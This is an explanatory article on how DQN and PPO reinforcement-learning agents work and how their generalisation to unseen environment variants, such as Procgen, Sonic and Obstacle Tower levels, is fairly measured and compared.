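# Generalisation of DQN and PPO to new environment variants

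## How DQN and PPO learn, and what a new variant asks of them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, picks an action, and then receives a numerical reward and the next observation. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the total reward the agent collects. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training searches for a policy with a high return.

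Researchers at DeepMind introduced deep Q-networks (DQN) in 2013, and researchers at OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017. DQN is a value-based method, which learns how much reward each action leads to and uses those estimates to choose actions. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions to raise expected reward. Practitioners often say that PPO copes better with environment variants, meaning versions of an environment that differ from the training version in layout, appearance, rules or physics. This is a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because the two algorithms also differ in several respects that have little to do with values or policies.

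A game on a five-by-five grid is enough to show how DQN and PPO work. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, sees the whole grid as a picture, and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal in the top-right corner earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There are no other rewards, and the episode ends after 20 moves if the agent hasn't reached the goal. A wall fills the middle column except for one gap, and a random seed determines which row the gap is in. Each gap position makes a different level, meaning one generated instance of the game. The shortest route always takes four moves up and four to the right, but their order depends on the gap.

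### How DQN learns

DQN uses discounted returns. A reward k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 1 to an agent standing next to it, 0.9 to an agent two moves away, and about 0.48 to an agent at the start. Let Q(s, a) be the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. To act optimally, an agent that knew these values would only need to pick the action with the highest value in its current state.

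The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this equation into a training rule for a neural network. The network, with weights θ, takes in the screen and puts out one number per action, so that a single pass yields all the values for a state. For every recorded step (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′) the algorithm computes a temporal-difference target,

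y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and then moves the weights so as to reduce the loss

(y − Q(s, a; θ))².

If the step ends the episode, the target is simply r.

Suppose the agent is two moves from the goal. It moves up, receives no reward and is now just left of the goal. If the network's highest estimate for the new square is 0.6, for moving right, the target is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If its estimate for moving up was 0.2, the loss is (0.54 − 0.2)² = 0.34², and the update raises that estimate. Once the estimate for moving right reaches its true value of 1, the target becomes 0.9, the correct value for moving up.

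Bootstrapping means training an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate. It slows learning, because the goal's value spreads back only one move per round of updates and takes eight rounds to reach the start. Errors spread the same way. If the network wrongly gave "left" a value of 1.2 in the square beside the goal, the maximum would select that value, and the target for a move into that square would be 1.08, more than any policy can earn. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) describes this overestimation as a known weakness of the maximisation step.

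Three further devices make the scheme workable. The first is the target network, a copy of the main network with weights θ⁻. The algorithm updates this copy only occasionally, so the targets stay fixed between updates while the main network moves towards them. The 2013 algorithm had no separate target network; it was added in the 2015 version, which is now standard.

The replay buffer stores past steps, typically the last million, and the algorithm trains on random draws from it. Mnih and colleagues argued that this lets each step be used in many updates and breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive frames. They also argued that it guards against a feedback loop between the agent's choices and its training data. If the best-looking action is to go left, new data come mostly from the left-hand side, and when the best-looking action changes, so do the data. DQN's developers reported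 in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when they turned replay off.

DQN explores by making a uniformly random move with probability ε and otherwise making the greedy move, the one with the highest estimated value. In the 2013 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there. If every move is random, a given eight-move route through the grid comes up on average once in 65,536 attempts. Hessel and colleagues identify the difficulty of discovering long alternative courses of action as the main limit of ε-greedy exploration.

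DQN is therefore off-policy, which means it learns about the greedy policy from data that other policies produced. Some of the moves in that data were random, and the buffer still holds steps from much earlier in training. In the grid, a batch might mix steps from a run through a gap in row 2 with steps from a run an hour earlier in which the agent walked into the wall.

### How PPO learns

PPO's network outputs a probability π(a | s) for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. PPO also learns a value function V(s), which estimates the discounted return the current policy will collect from state s. PPO uses V to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not to choose actions.

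PPO trains in rounds. In the Atari experiments in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017), eight copies of the agent each played 128 steps per round. The algorithm made three passes over these 1,024 steps in small batches, then discarded them and collected new ones with the updated policy. This makes PPO on-policy, though only approximately, because during the second and third passes the policy already differs slightly from the one that gathered the data.

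The judgement of each action is its advantage. PPO first computes a one-step surprise,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and then adds up the surprises that follow, with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

until the recorded segment ends. The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the one-step surprise remains; at 1 the formula becomes the actual discounted rewards of the segment, plus the value estimate at its end, minus V(sₜ). Schulman and colleagues used 0.95. Take an untrained agent in the grid, with V near zero everywhere, that stumbles along a shortest route. With γ = 0.9 its very first move receives an advantage of (0.9 × 0.95)⁷, about 0.33, in the same round. One-step bootstrapping would have needed eight.

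An update should make actions with positive advantage more likely, but several passes over the same data can push the policy much too far. PPO therefore tracks the probability ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

which equals 1 before the update, and maximises the average over the batch of the clipped objective

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â ).

Here ε is the width of the clipping range, often 0.2, and is unrelated to the ε in DQN's exploration. Suppose the old policy moved right with probability 0.25 in the square before the gap, and the advantage of doing so was 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.30 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the objective to 0.6. Raising it further to 0.40 leaves the objective at 0.6 because of the clipping. For an action with the same old probability but an advantage of −0.5, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 0.20. Taking the minimum matters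 when the probability moves the wrong way. If the probability of that bad action has risen to 0.40, the objective is the unclipped −0.8 rather than the clipped −0.6, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

Clipping only removes an incentive for large policy changes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it neither strictly limits the size of an update nor guarantees safety. An update for one square can still change the probabilities in another through the weights they share. Clipping still has a large effect. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty. The second average is negative because of a single task, on which the unclipped version did very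 badly.

The complete objective has two more terms. One subtracts the squared error of V, and when the policy and value function share layers, this error also shapes the features the policy uses. The other adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. Entropy is 1.39 when four moves are equally likely and 0 when one move is certain. The bonus keeps the agent from settling on one action as early as it otherwise would. Schulman and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.01 on Atari and left it out of the robotics runs.

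### Differences other than value against policy

PPO also learns value estimates and bootstraps from them, so the two algorithms differ less sharply than their names suggest. DQN uses its value estimates to choose actions, while PPO uses them only during training, to judge the actions its policy took. Each algorithm usually comes with its own set of other design choices.

| Design choice | Standard DQN | Standard PPO |
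|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Off-policy: steps from current and much older policies | On-policy: steps from the latest policy |
| Reuse of data | Random draws over a long period | A few passes, then new data |
| Length of targets | One step | Many steps, blended by λ |
| Action rule | Greedy, apart from the random share | Sampled from the policy's probabilities |
| Exploration | Uniform random moves on a preset schedule, at the same rate in every state | The policy's own spread, which can differ from state to state, plus an entropy bonus |
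| Restraint on updates | A slow-moving target network; no direct restraint on behaviour | Clipping of the probability ratio |

How an agent chooses actions affects how much a small update changes its behaviour. If DQN's value estimates in the starting square are 0.47 for "up" and 0.46 for "right", the agent goes up every time, and an update that shifts either estimate by 0.02 can make it go right every time instead. A PPO policy that chooses between the two moves with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48 hardly changes after a similar shift. At test time, an experimenter can also let PPO take its most probable action or add random moves to DQN, so a fair comparison has to fix how each agent chooses its actions.

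None of these choices is tied to its family. Value-based agents can use longer targets or explore in other ways, and a policy-gradient method can use a replay buffer. ACER, one of PPO's rivals in the original Atari comparison, is an actor-critic method with experience replay. Actor-critic methods, including PPO, learn both a policy and a value function. When Schulman and colleagues averaged scores over all of training, PPO won 30 of the 49 games and ACER won 18, but on the last hundred episodes ACER won 28 and PPO 19. Those scores come from the training games, so they don't measure performance on new variants, but they do show that a policy-gradient method can work well with replay. A gap between DQN and PPO on an unseen level could come from any row of the table, or from several at once, and the cause can be identified only with experiments that change one row at a time.

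### Relatives of the two algorithms

Many of the published comparisons use neither algorithm in its plain form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) groups C51, QR-DQN and Rainbow as improved value-based methods. C51 replaces DQN's single value for each action with a probability distribution over 51 fixed returns, but still chooses the action with the highest mean. On a slippery version of the grid, it could represent a return that is usually 0.48 and sometimes 0, where DQN would store one number in between. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced C51, reports that it had overtaken a fully trained DQN on 45 of 57 Atari games after a quarter of the usual training. QR-DQN instead fixes the probabilities and learns the corresponding returns, called quantiles. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017)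 presents it as DQN with a wider output layer and a different loss and optimiser.

Rainbow combines six additions to DQN in one agent. It learns distributions over returns, as C51 does, and uses three-step targets, which would carry the goal's reward back to the start of the grid in three rounds. To curb overestimation, it selects the bootstrap action with one network and evaluates it with the other. It replays steps with large errors more often, and its network estimates the value of a state separately from the advantages of the actions. Adjustable noise inside the network replaces ε-greedy moves, so the amount of exploration can vary between states. Rainbow is still value-based, but it differs from plain DQN's column in the table in target length and exploration, and partly in how it reuses data.

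A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a policy-gradient method like PPO. It also collects short segments from parallel copies of the environment and computes advantages over several steps, but it makes one plain gradient update per batch, without PPO's ratio or clipping. IMPALA, a DeepMind system from 2018, is an actor-critic policy-gradient method in which many machines play and send their data to a central learner. The data is mildly off-policy because the machines' policies lag slightly behind the learner's, so the learner reweights it. "IMPALA" is also the name of the convolutional network introduced with the system. Other researchers often use that network with PPO or value-based agents, so "IMPALA" in a table of results may refer to the network rather than the learning algorithm.

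### Training return, test return and the generalisation gap

An environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. Classic Atari experiments train and test on the same MDP. In a single level of the grid with the gap in the top row, an agent can learn "four up, four right" and score perfectly without using the position of the gap.

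*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes variants using the contextual MDP, which it credits to Hallak and colleagues (2015). A contextual MDP adds a context c, which may be a seed, an identifier or a list of parameters. The context stays constant during an episode but can change between episodes. Transitions, rewards, starting states and the way the state appears to the agent may all depend on the context, but the set of actions is fixed. In the grid, the context is the row of the gap. Each of its five values gives one ordinary MDP, and together these form the contextual MDP. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context. It can see the gap in the picture, but a change in how slippery the floor is would not alter the picture.

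An experiment then needs a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The training return is the policy's expected return averaged over the former, the test return is the same average over the latter, and

generalisation gap = training return − test return.

The tests are zero-shot: the agent does no further training on the test contexts.

An agent might train with the gap in rows 1, 2 and 4, then reach the goal every time in those levels and half the time when the gap is in row 3 or 5. Its training return is 1 and its test return on the unseen levels is 0.5, so the generalisation gap is 0.5. Testing on all five levels would give a return of 0.8 and a generalisation gap of only 0.2. Procgen, a widely used suite of generated games, uses 200 training levels and also includes them in the test distribution. The overlap hardly matters there because the training levels are such a small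 share of what the generator can produce.

Kirk and colleagues stress that a small gap doesn't always mean an agent generalises well. An agent that moves at random rarely finds the goal in any level, so its training and test returns are almost equal and its gap is close to zero. A weak learner with training and test returns of 0.4 and 0.35 also has a smaller gap than a strong one with returns of 1 and 0.5, although the strong one does better on the unseen levels. The survey therefore recommends test return as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement, for example where a user cares more about a predictable result than the highest average. This matters for DQN and PPO because either can show a small gap just by learning the training levels badly.

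### Kinds of variant

If training and test levels come from the same generator, a test level can be new to the agent but of the same kind as those it trained on. For example, an agent trained with the gap in rows 1, 2 and 4 might be tested with the gap in row 3. A level with a second wall or a grid twice the size is outside the training range, because no seed of the original generator could have produced it. Kirk and colleagues call a test on levels from the training distribution IID (independent and identically distributed) and a test on levels from a different distribution OOD (out-of-distribution). Success in one is weak evidence about the other.

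The kind of change matters just as much. If only the appearance changes, such as red walls instead of grey, the best move in every square stays the same, and the agent only needs to treat the new picture like the old one. A change of layout, such as a gap in another row, alters the best moves, but the picture contains the information needed to find them. The picture also contains the necessary information when the starting position changes. Hessel and colleagues ran a mild test of this on Atari. They started some evaluation episodes from points in human play and took the difference in score as a sign of how far an agent had over-fitted to its own trajectories.

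Changes in dynamics are harder to detect. If the floor becomes slippery, so that one move in five slides sideways, the agent sees the same picture and can detect the change only from the effects of its moves. The old policy sometimes still works well after a change in dynamics, but it fails immediately if the variant swaps left and right. Only a policy with some memory of earlier steps could then correct itself within the episode. Plain DQN receives four stacked frames and no record of its own actions, which gives it little information for detecting the swap.

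A change of reward can leave even less of what the agent learned useful. Suppose reaching the goal now gives no reward and reaching the bottom-right corner gives 1, with nothing in the picture to show the change. The agent still has to pass through the gap, so what it learned about the squares left of the wall remains useful. Beyond the wall, DQN's values and PPO's preferences both lead it towards the top corner instead of the bottom one. In a milder case, a coin gives a smaller reward than the goal in training but a larger one in the variant. Implementation details matter here because Mnih and colleagues set all positive rewards to 1 during training, which hides the difference between large and small rewards.

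Real tasks mix these kinds. In the survey's example of a self-driving car, weather and light change what the car observes, the city changes where it starts, the road surface changes the dynamics, and the destination changes the reward. Kirk and colleagues also note that it is easy to construct contextual MDPs in which an agent cannot generalise to new contexts without prior knowledge of them. The unmarked corner is one of these, so any difference between DQN and PPO on it would be due to luck.

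## How a fair comparison is set up

Any one experiment comparing PPO with DQN tests a particular version of each, with its own learning rate, network, training budget and test procedure. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call a version with every setting chosen a fully specified algorithm. The result supports a general claim such as "PPO generalises better than DQN" only if the experimenter's choices didn't favour either algorithm, and some of those choices can change the results enough to reverse the ranking.

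### Levels and budgets

The standard Procgen test, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, allows 25 million steps of training on 200 levels. The number of training levels matters because an agent with only a few can memorise a route through each. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu point out in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that with unlimited levels, the difficulty becomes learning good behaviour for all of them quickly enough. Crafter, a survival game, has an unlimited supply because it builds a new world for every episode, and it has no separate set of test worlds. The ranking of PPO and DQN could change with the number of levels, so a careful study trains both at several numbers of levels.

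Both agents should also be tested on the same levels. By default, Procgen picks levels at random for each test, without a fixed seed. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, re-tested the same trained PPO agents on three of these random sets of levels in heist, a game of collecting keys and opening locks. The p-value for the difference in test return between two network designs ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05, so the difference was significant for some sets of levels but not others.

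The training budget can be measured in steps, episodes or computing time. Patterson and colleagues prefer a fixed number of steps to a fixed number of episodes, because episodes vary in length. When progress is counted in episodes, an agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode can appear, by its second, to learn much faster than an agent that found the goal in 100 steps.

Agents trained for the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computation. Jiang and colleagues built EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), a value-based agent that extends QR-DQN with five separate output heads and explores actions whose value the heads disagree on. With their settings, EDE makes one update for every 64 new steps, and each head trains on 512 stored steps per update, so it uses each step about eight times on average. PPO, with Keshari's settings, uses each step three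 times. EDE also runs about 2.4 times slower than QR-DQN. Researchers can report results for both equal steps and equal computing time, since equal steps are a fair budget when experience is scarce, as with a physical robot, but equal computing time is fairer when the simulator takes little computation to run.

### Tuning effort and network

A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied eleven of them for PPO, eight for DQN and seven for a third algorithm, on small control and grid tasks and simulated robots. The worst value they tried performed within a standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. The most important hyperparameter changed from task to task.

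The tuning method also mattered. Eimer and colleagues used two automatic tuners for PPO on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing up. Both tuners searched the same settings with a budget of ten full training runs, but PPO's average score, where lower is better, was 71 with one and 305 with the other. These agents trained and tested on the same task, so the result is not evidence about new variants, but it shows that unequal tuning alone could produce a large difference between PPO and DQN.

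Tuning effort also differs within the Procgen comparisons. Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE on a single game, bigfish, and kept those settings for the other fifteen. The published results for IDAAC, a PPO-based method in the same comparison, used settings tuned separately for each game. This difference may explain some of the cases where EDE scored below IDAAC, but it cannot explain those where EDE scored higher.

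Settings can also overfit. Eimer and colleagues found that the best values depend strongly on the random seeds used in tuning, and they recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. The same reasoning applies to levels in a study of generalisation, so the experimenter needs one set for training, another for choosing the settings, and a third that stays unused until the final test. Patterson and colleagues propose adding fresh training runs after tuning, since the best-scoring setting may have done well partly by luck. They also propose checking that the chosen value wasn't at the edge of the range tested, because a better one might lie just outside it.

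Differences between networks are easy to overlook because default implementations come with their own. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) compares PPO and PQN, a recent value-based method, on Atari. Their default networks have layers of the same size, but only PQN's uses layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a layer on a common scale.

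The choice of network can greatly affect test returns. Keshari trained PPO with identical settings on the usual IMPALA image network and on a variant that combines coarse and fine features. In bigfish, the average test return over three runs was 1.2 with the usual network and 4.4 with the variant. If a study had paired one network with PPO and the other with DQN, readers could easily have mistaken the effect of the network for an effect of the learning algorithm.

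### Why the gap alone misleads

Miner, a Procgen game in which the agent digs for diamonds, offers a real case of a weak learner with a small generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues give these returns after 25 million steps:

| Agent | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| EDE | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

PPO plays new levels fairly well, while EDE has hardly learned the game and is useless on new levels. A ranking by gap would still put EDE far ahead, because its gap is about an eighth of PPO's.

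Dividing by the training return doesn't fix the measure. PPO keeps 72% of its training return on new levels and EDE keeps 64%, so the two agents look similar even though their performance is very different.

There are two better ways to compare DQN and PPO. The simpler is to rank them by test return, as Kirk and colleagues recommend. In miner, PPO wins by 8.4 to 0.7. This ranking shows which agent does better on new levels, but it doesn't separate how well an agent learned the training levels from how well that learning carried over.

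To separate them, an experimenter can compare gaps at similar training returns by saving copies of both agents throughout training, testing every copy, and plotting test return against training return. If PPO's curve lies above DQN's, PPO generalises better at the same training return. In heist, the final training returns are already close, at 7.1 for PPO and 7.2 for EDE, and the test returns are 2.5 and 1.5. Miner has no useful match, because EDE's training return never rises above a level at which PPO would also have learned almost nothing.

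### Scores, runs and intervals

Procgen's games pay on very different scales, so researchers normalise returns before averaging them. The usual min–max formula is

normalised score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R is the agent's return and the two constants are fixed for each game. In miner they are 1.5 and 13, which gives PPO a test score of 0.60 and EDE one of −0.07. A negative score is possible because R_min is the return of an agent that trained without seeing the screen, and an agent can do worse than that.

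Some papers instead divide each return by PPO's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) advises against this on Procgen because a few games then dominate the mean. For example, EDE's test return in dodgeball is more than eight times PPO's, so on the PPO-normalised scale dodgeball counts as much in the average as eight games in which the two agents tie. On the min–max scale, dodgeball raises EDE's average over sixteen games by only about 0.04 relative to PPO's.

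A fair comparison also depends on how the scores are averaged. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Sixteen games with five runs each give 80 scores, and the IQM averages the middle 40. A game with exceptional scores has little effect on the IQM, which also varies less between sets of runs than the median does.

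Agarwal and colleagues measured how much results vary between training runs by training five agents 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drawing small samples of runs and treating each sample as a separate study. When they compared median scores, they needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement with confidence and about 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Published studies typically used three to ten runs. With the interquartile mean (IQM), they needed far fewer runs than with the median.

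The interquartile mean (IQM) can hide games in which DQN-like agents do much worse than PPO, because it leaves out the top and bottom quarters of scores. Jiang and colleagues name four of the sixteen games, including miner, in which value-based methods still do much worse. If the scores from these games fall in the bottom quarter, the IQM doesn't reflect how low they are. EDE beats IDAAC on the IQM but only matches it on the mean. A comparison should therefore report the average together with either each game's score or a performance profile, which plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score.

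An average also needs a confidence interval, which a stratified bootstrap can provide. The experimenter draws five runs with replacement from each game's five, computes the IQM over all the games, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap is called "stratified" because the runs are drawn within each game, which preserves every game's weight. Agarwal and colleagues found these intervals reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. If two agents' intervals overlap, the experimenter should compute an interval for the difference between their IQMs.

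Agarwal and colleagues also estimate the probability that one agent beats another on a randomly chosen game. On Procgen, the PPO-based method UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, even though UCB-DrAC's developers had claimed an improvement over PLR.

A fair comparison requires both scores to come from the same test procedure. On Atari, the agent CURL seemed better than another agent, DER, because CURL's reported score was its best during evaluation, not its score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

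A comparison on Procgen carries a similar risk. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports an interquartile mean of 0.39 on unseen levels for a stabilised form of Q-learning, against 0.27 for PPO. The medians are closer, at 0.40 and 0.38. The PPO figures come from the original Procgen paper. The new agent was tested with exploration switched off, whereas Procgen's released code samples PPO's actions and averages its test returns during training. These differences in procedure could account for part of the lead.

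### The random floor and the choice of action

Keshari examined how much the choice of action at test time matters for PPO. The reference point is the random floor, which is the return of a uniformly random policy on the same levels under the same test procedure. Measuring it takes minutes, but most published Procgen results omit it.

Keshari trained PPO on eight of Procgen's sixteen games for 8 million steps, with 200 training levels and 100 held-out levels. Each game had six runs, three with each of the two networks. Each trained agent then played 384 episodes on each set of levels with sampled actions and another 384 with greedy actions, where PPO always takes the most probable action. The first three columns of numbers are returns on held-out levels.

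| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy | Gap, sampled | Gap, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
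| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

In miner, PPO scored five times as high as a random policy when its actions were sampled, but the same weights scored below the random policy in all six runs when actions were chosen greedily. A researcher who tested only greedy actions would have concluded that PPO had learned nothing useful for new levels. In fruitbot, greedy actions scored higher than sampled ones in every run, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

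Keshari suggests that a greedy agent may keep repeating a failing route that random moves would eventually get it out of, but did not isolate this cause. Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. If a policy in miner gives each of three equivalent left moves a probability of 0.20 and "up" 0.25, the total probability of moving left is 0.60, but the greedy action is "up". Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The return in miner was still 0.47, so duplicate actions are probably not the main explanation.

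The duplicate actions also make entropy a poor sign of whether training has worked. The Miner policy has 77% of the maximum possible entropy, which looks close to random play, but about two thirds of that entropy comes from choosing among actions with identical effects.

Results on heist show why a generalisation gap should be reported alongside the return from random play. PPO's gap there is statistically solid, yet its sampled test return is indistinguishable from random play. When Keshari trained for 25 million steps with more parallel copies of the game, the training return rose to 6.94 but the test return stayed at 3.00. The random-play return also affects how to interpret the matched comparison by Jiang and colleagues, because their heist test returns of 2.5 for PPO and 1.5 for EDE are both below the random-play return of 3.15. This comparison is rough because the levels and procedures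 differ, but neither agent shows any sign of having learned something that works on new levels.

Keshari then read the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents. In nine of them, the test code does not specify sampling, which comes from a default value or from the training code. Six report test returns as a running average taken during training, which mixes successive versions of the policy. They average training returns the same way, so the two are at least comparable. Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong.

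The study is a small preprint by one independent researcher, who used AI assistants for code, analysis scripts and editing. It covers one algorithm and half of Procgen's games. The agents were weak, with an average min–max score of 0.19 on held-out levels, partly because training was short and the study didn't treat rewards in the usual way. Weakly trained policies tend to spread their probabilities widely, which makes sampled and greedy actions differ most. A fully trained PPO agent might show smaller differences, although the difference on heist was still large after 25 million steps. Keshari also wrote the analysis plan after seeing a first round of results. The miner result is large and consistent enough to hold despite these limitations, but the size of the effect in stronger agents is still unknown.

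### Separating the learning method from the action rule

Keshari trained no DQN agents, so any conclusion about DQN from that study is an inference. Researchers usually test PPO with sampled actions and value-based agents with greedy or nearly greedy ones. In the code for Impoola, a network design from 2025, the PPO agent samples and the DQN agent acts greedily. In the code for EDE, the PPO baseline samples, while EDE takes a random action 5% of the time and its top-ranked action otherwise. Each rule suits its agent, but comparing agents that use different rules mixes the effect of the learning method with that of the action rule. In miner, a DQN agent that scored 3 would lose to Keshari's sampled PPO agent but beat the same agent acting greedily.

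One way to separate the two effects is to freeze the trained networks and test each under several rules on identical levels: greedy, greedy with 5% random moves, and sampled. DQN has no action probabilities to sample from, but an experimenter can derive some from its values with a softmax,

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Take the starting square of the grid game, with values of 0.47 for "up" and 0.46 for "right", and ignore the other moves. At τ = 0.01 the agent goes up 73% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 about 52%. The experimenter could choose τ on the tuning levels so that DQN's average entropy matches PPO's.

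If PPO led under every action-selection rule, the choice of rule could not fully explain its lead. If the lead disappeared once DQN also sampled its actions, the rule would be the more likely cause. Neither test is perfectly neutral, because PPO trains its sampled policy rather than the greedy one, and DQN never trains a softmax policy. The main result should therefore use each agent's usual rule, with results under the other rules reported beside it. A further control would be to phase out PPO's entropy bonus late in training, which might make its sampled and greedy policies nearly the same.

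Jiang and colleagues held the action-selection rule constant in a small grid experiment, where Q-learning and a policy-gradient method both took their top-ranked action at test time. The large Procgen comparisons need the same control.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

1. How many levels did the agents train on, and does the ranking hold at more than one number?
2. Did both agents play the same test levels, and did the researchers keep those levels out of the tuning?
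3. Did both agents get the same number of steps? How much computing time did each use?
4. Did the researchers tune both agents equally hard, or did one arrive with settings already refined for the benchmark?
5. Are the networks the same, including normalisation layers?
6. Did the researchers run the PPO baseline themselves, or copy its scores from an earlier paper with a different test procedure?
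7. How did each agent choose its actions at test time? A result that holds under both greedy and sampled actions is stronger than one that holds under either alone.
8. What are the training and test returns? A gap without them is uninterpretable, and a comparison of gaps needs similar training returns.
9. How far above the random floor is each test return?
10. How many training runs are there per game? Three are too few for a trustworthy bootstrap interval; ten are much better.
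11. Is there an interval for the difference between the agents, and do the results for single games support the average?

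## Tests on unseen generated levels

The most direct test of the claim about PPO is to train agents on some levels of a game and score them on others. Researchers began in 2018 with the existing levels of a commercial game, and soon moved to generators that can build as many levels as an experiment needs. Most of them compared PPO with Rainbow or another improved version of DQN, and only a few trained plain DQN.

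### Sonic and Obstacle Tower

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) splits 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games into 47 for training and 11 for testing. The test levels mostly contain objects and textures from the training levels, arranged in new layouts. An agent earns up to 9,000 points for progress through a level and up to 1,000 more for speed. Each agent kept learning for a million steps on every test level, so the test wasn't zero-shot. The agent's score on a level was its average over all the episodes it played there.

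| Agent | Starting from scratch on the test level | After joint training on the 47 training levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 |
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |

Joint training more than doubled PPO's score on new levels and raised Rainbow's by only 8%. This difference doesn't by itself show that PPO carries more over to new levels, because PPO also had much more room to improve. From scratch, it scored well below the 1,904 points of a simple script that ignored the screen and replayed its most rewarding button sequences. PPO may also have gained more because it learned the training levels far better during joint training, averaging 5,084 points on them against Rainbow's 3,152.

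PPO finished 159 points ahead of Rainbow on the test levels, but the standard deviation of Rainbow's score over three runs was 170. Rainbow also did better on five of the eleven levels, so the result doesn't establish that either agent was ahead after joint training. Both were far behind the human players, who averaged 7,438.

A zero-shot score would measure generalisation to new variants more directly. Nichol and colleagues plotted one only for PPO, and it hardly rose after the first few million steps of joint training, although PPO kept improving on the training levels for far longer.

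Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) compared PPO and Rainbow zero-shot on generated levels of *Obstacle Tower*, a game in which the agent climbs a three-dimensional tower one floor at a time, past pits, enemies, puzzles and locked doors. A generator builds the floor plans, rooms, lighting and textures from a seed. The researchers trained each algorithm for 20 million steps, either on one fixed tower or on 100 towers, and then counted the floors each agent cleared.

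| Training towers | Agent | Fixed tower | Unseen towers | Unseen towers with a new visual theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPO | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | Rainbow | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | PPO | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | Rainbow | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

After training on 100 towers, Rainbow cleared more than four times as many floors of unseen towers as PPO did. Juliani and colleagues suggest that off-policy learning may have helped by letting Rainbow draw on more diverse experience. The results from training on one tower count against this as a full explanation, because Rainbow had a replay buffer there too and still fell from 7.0 floors to 1.0 on unseen towers, slightly below PPO.

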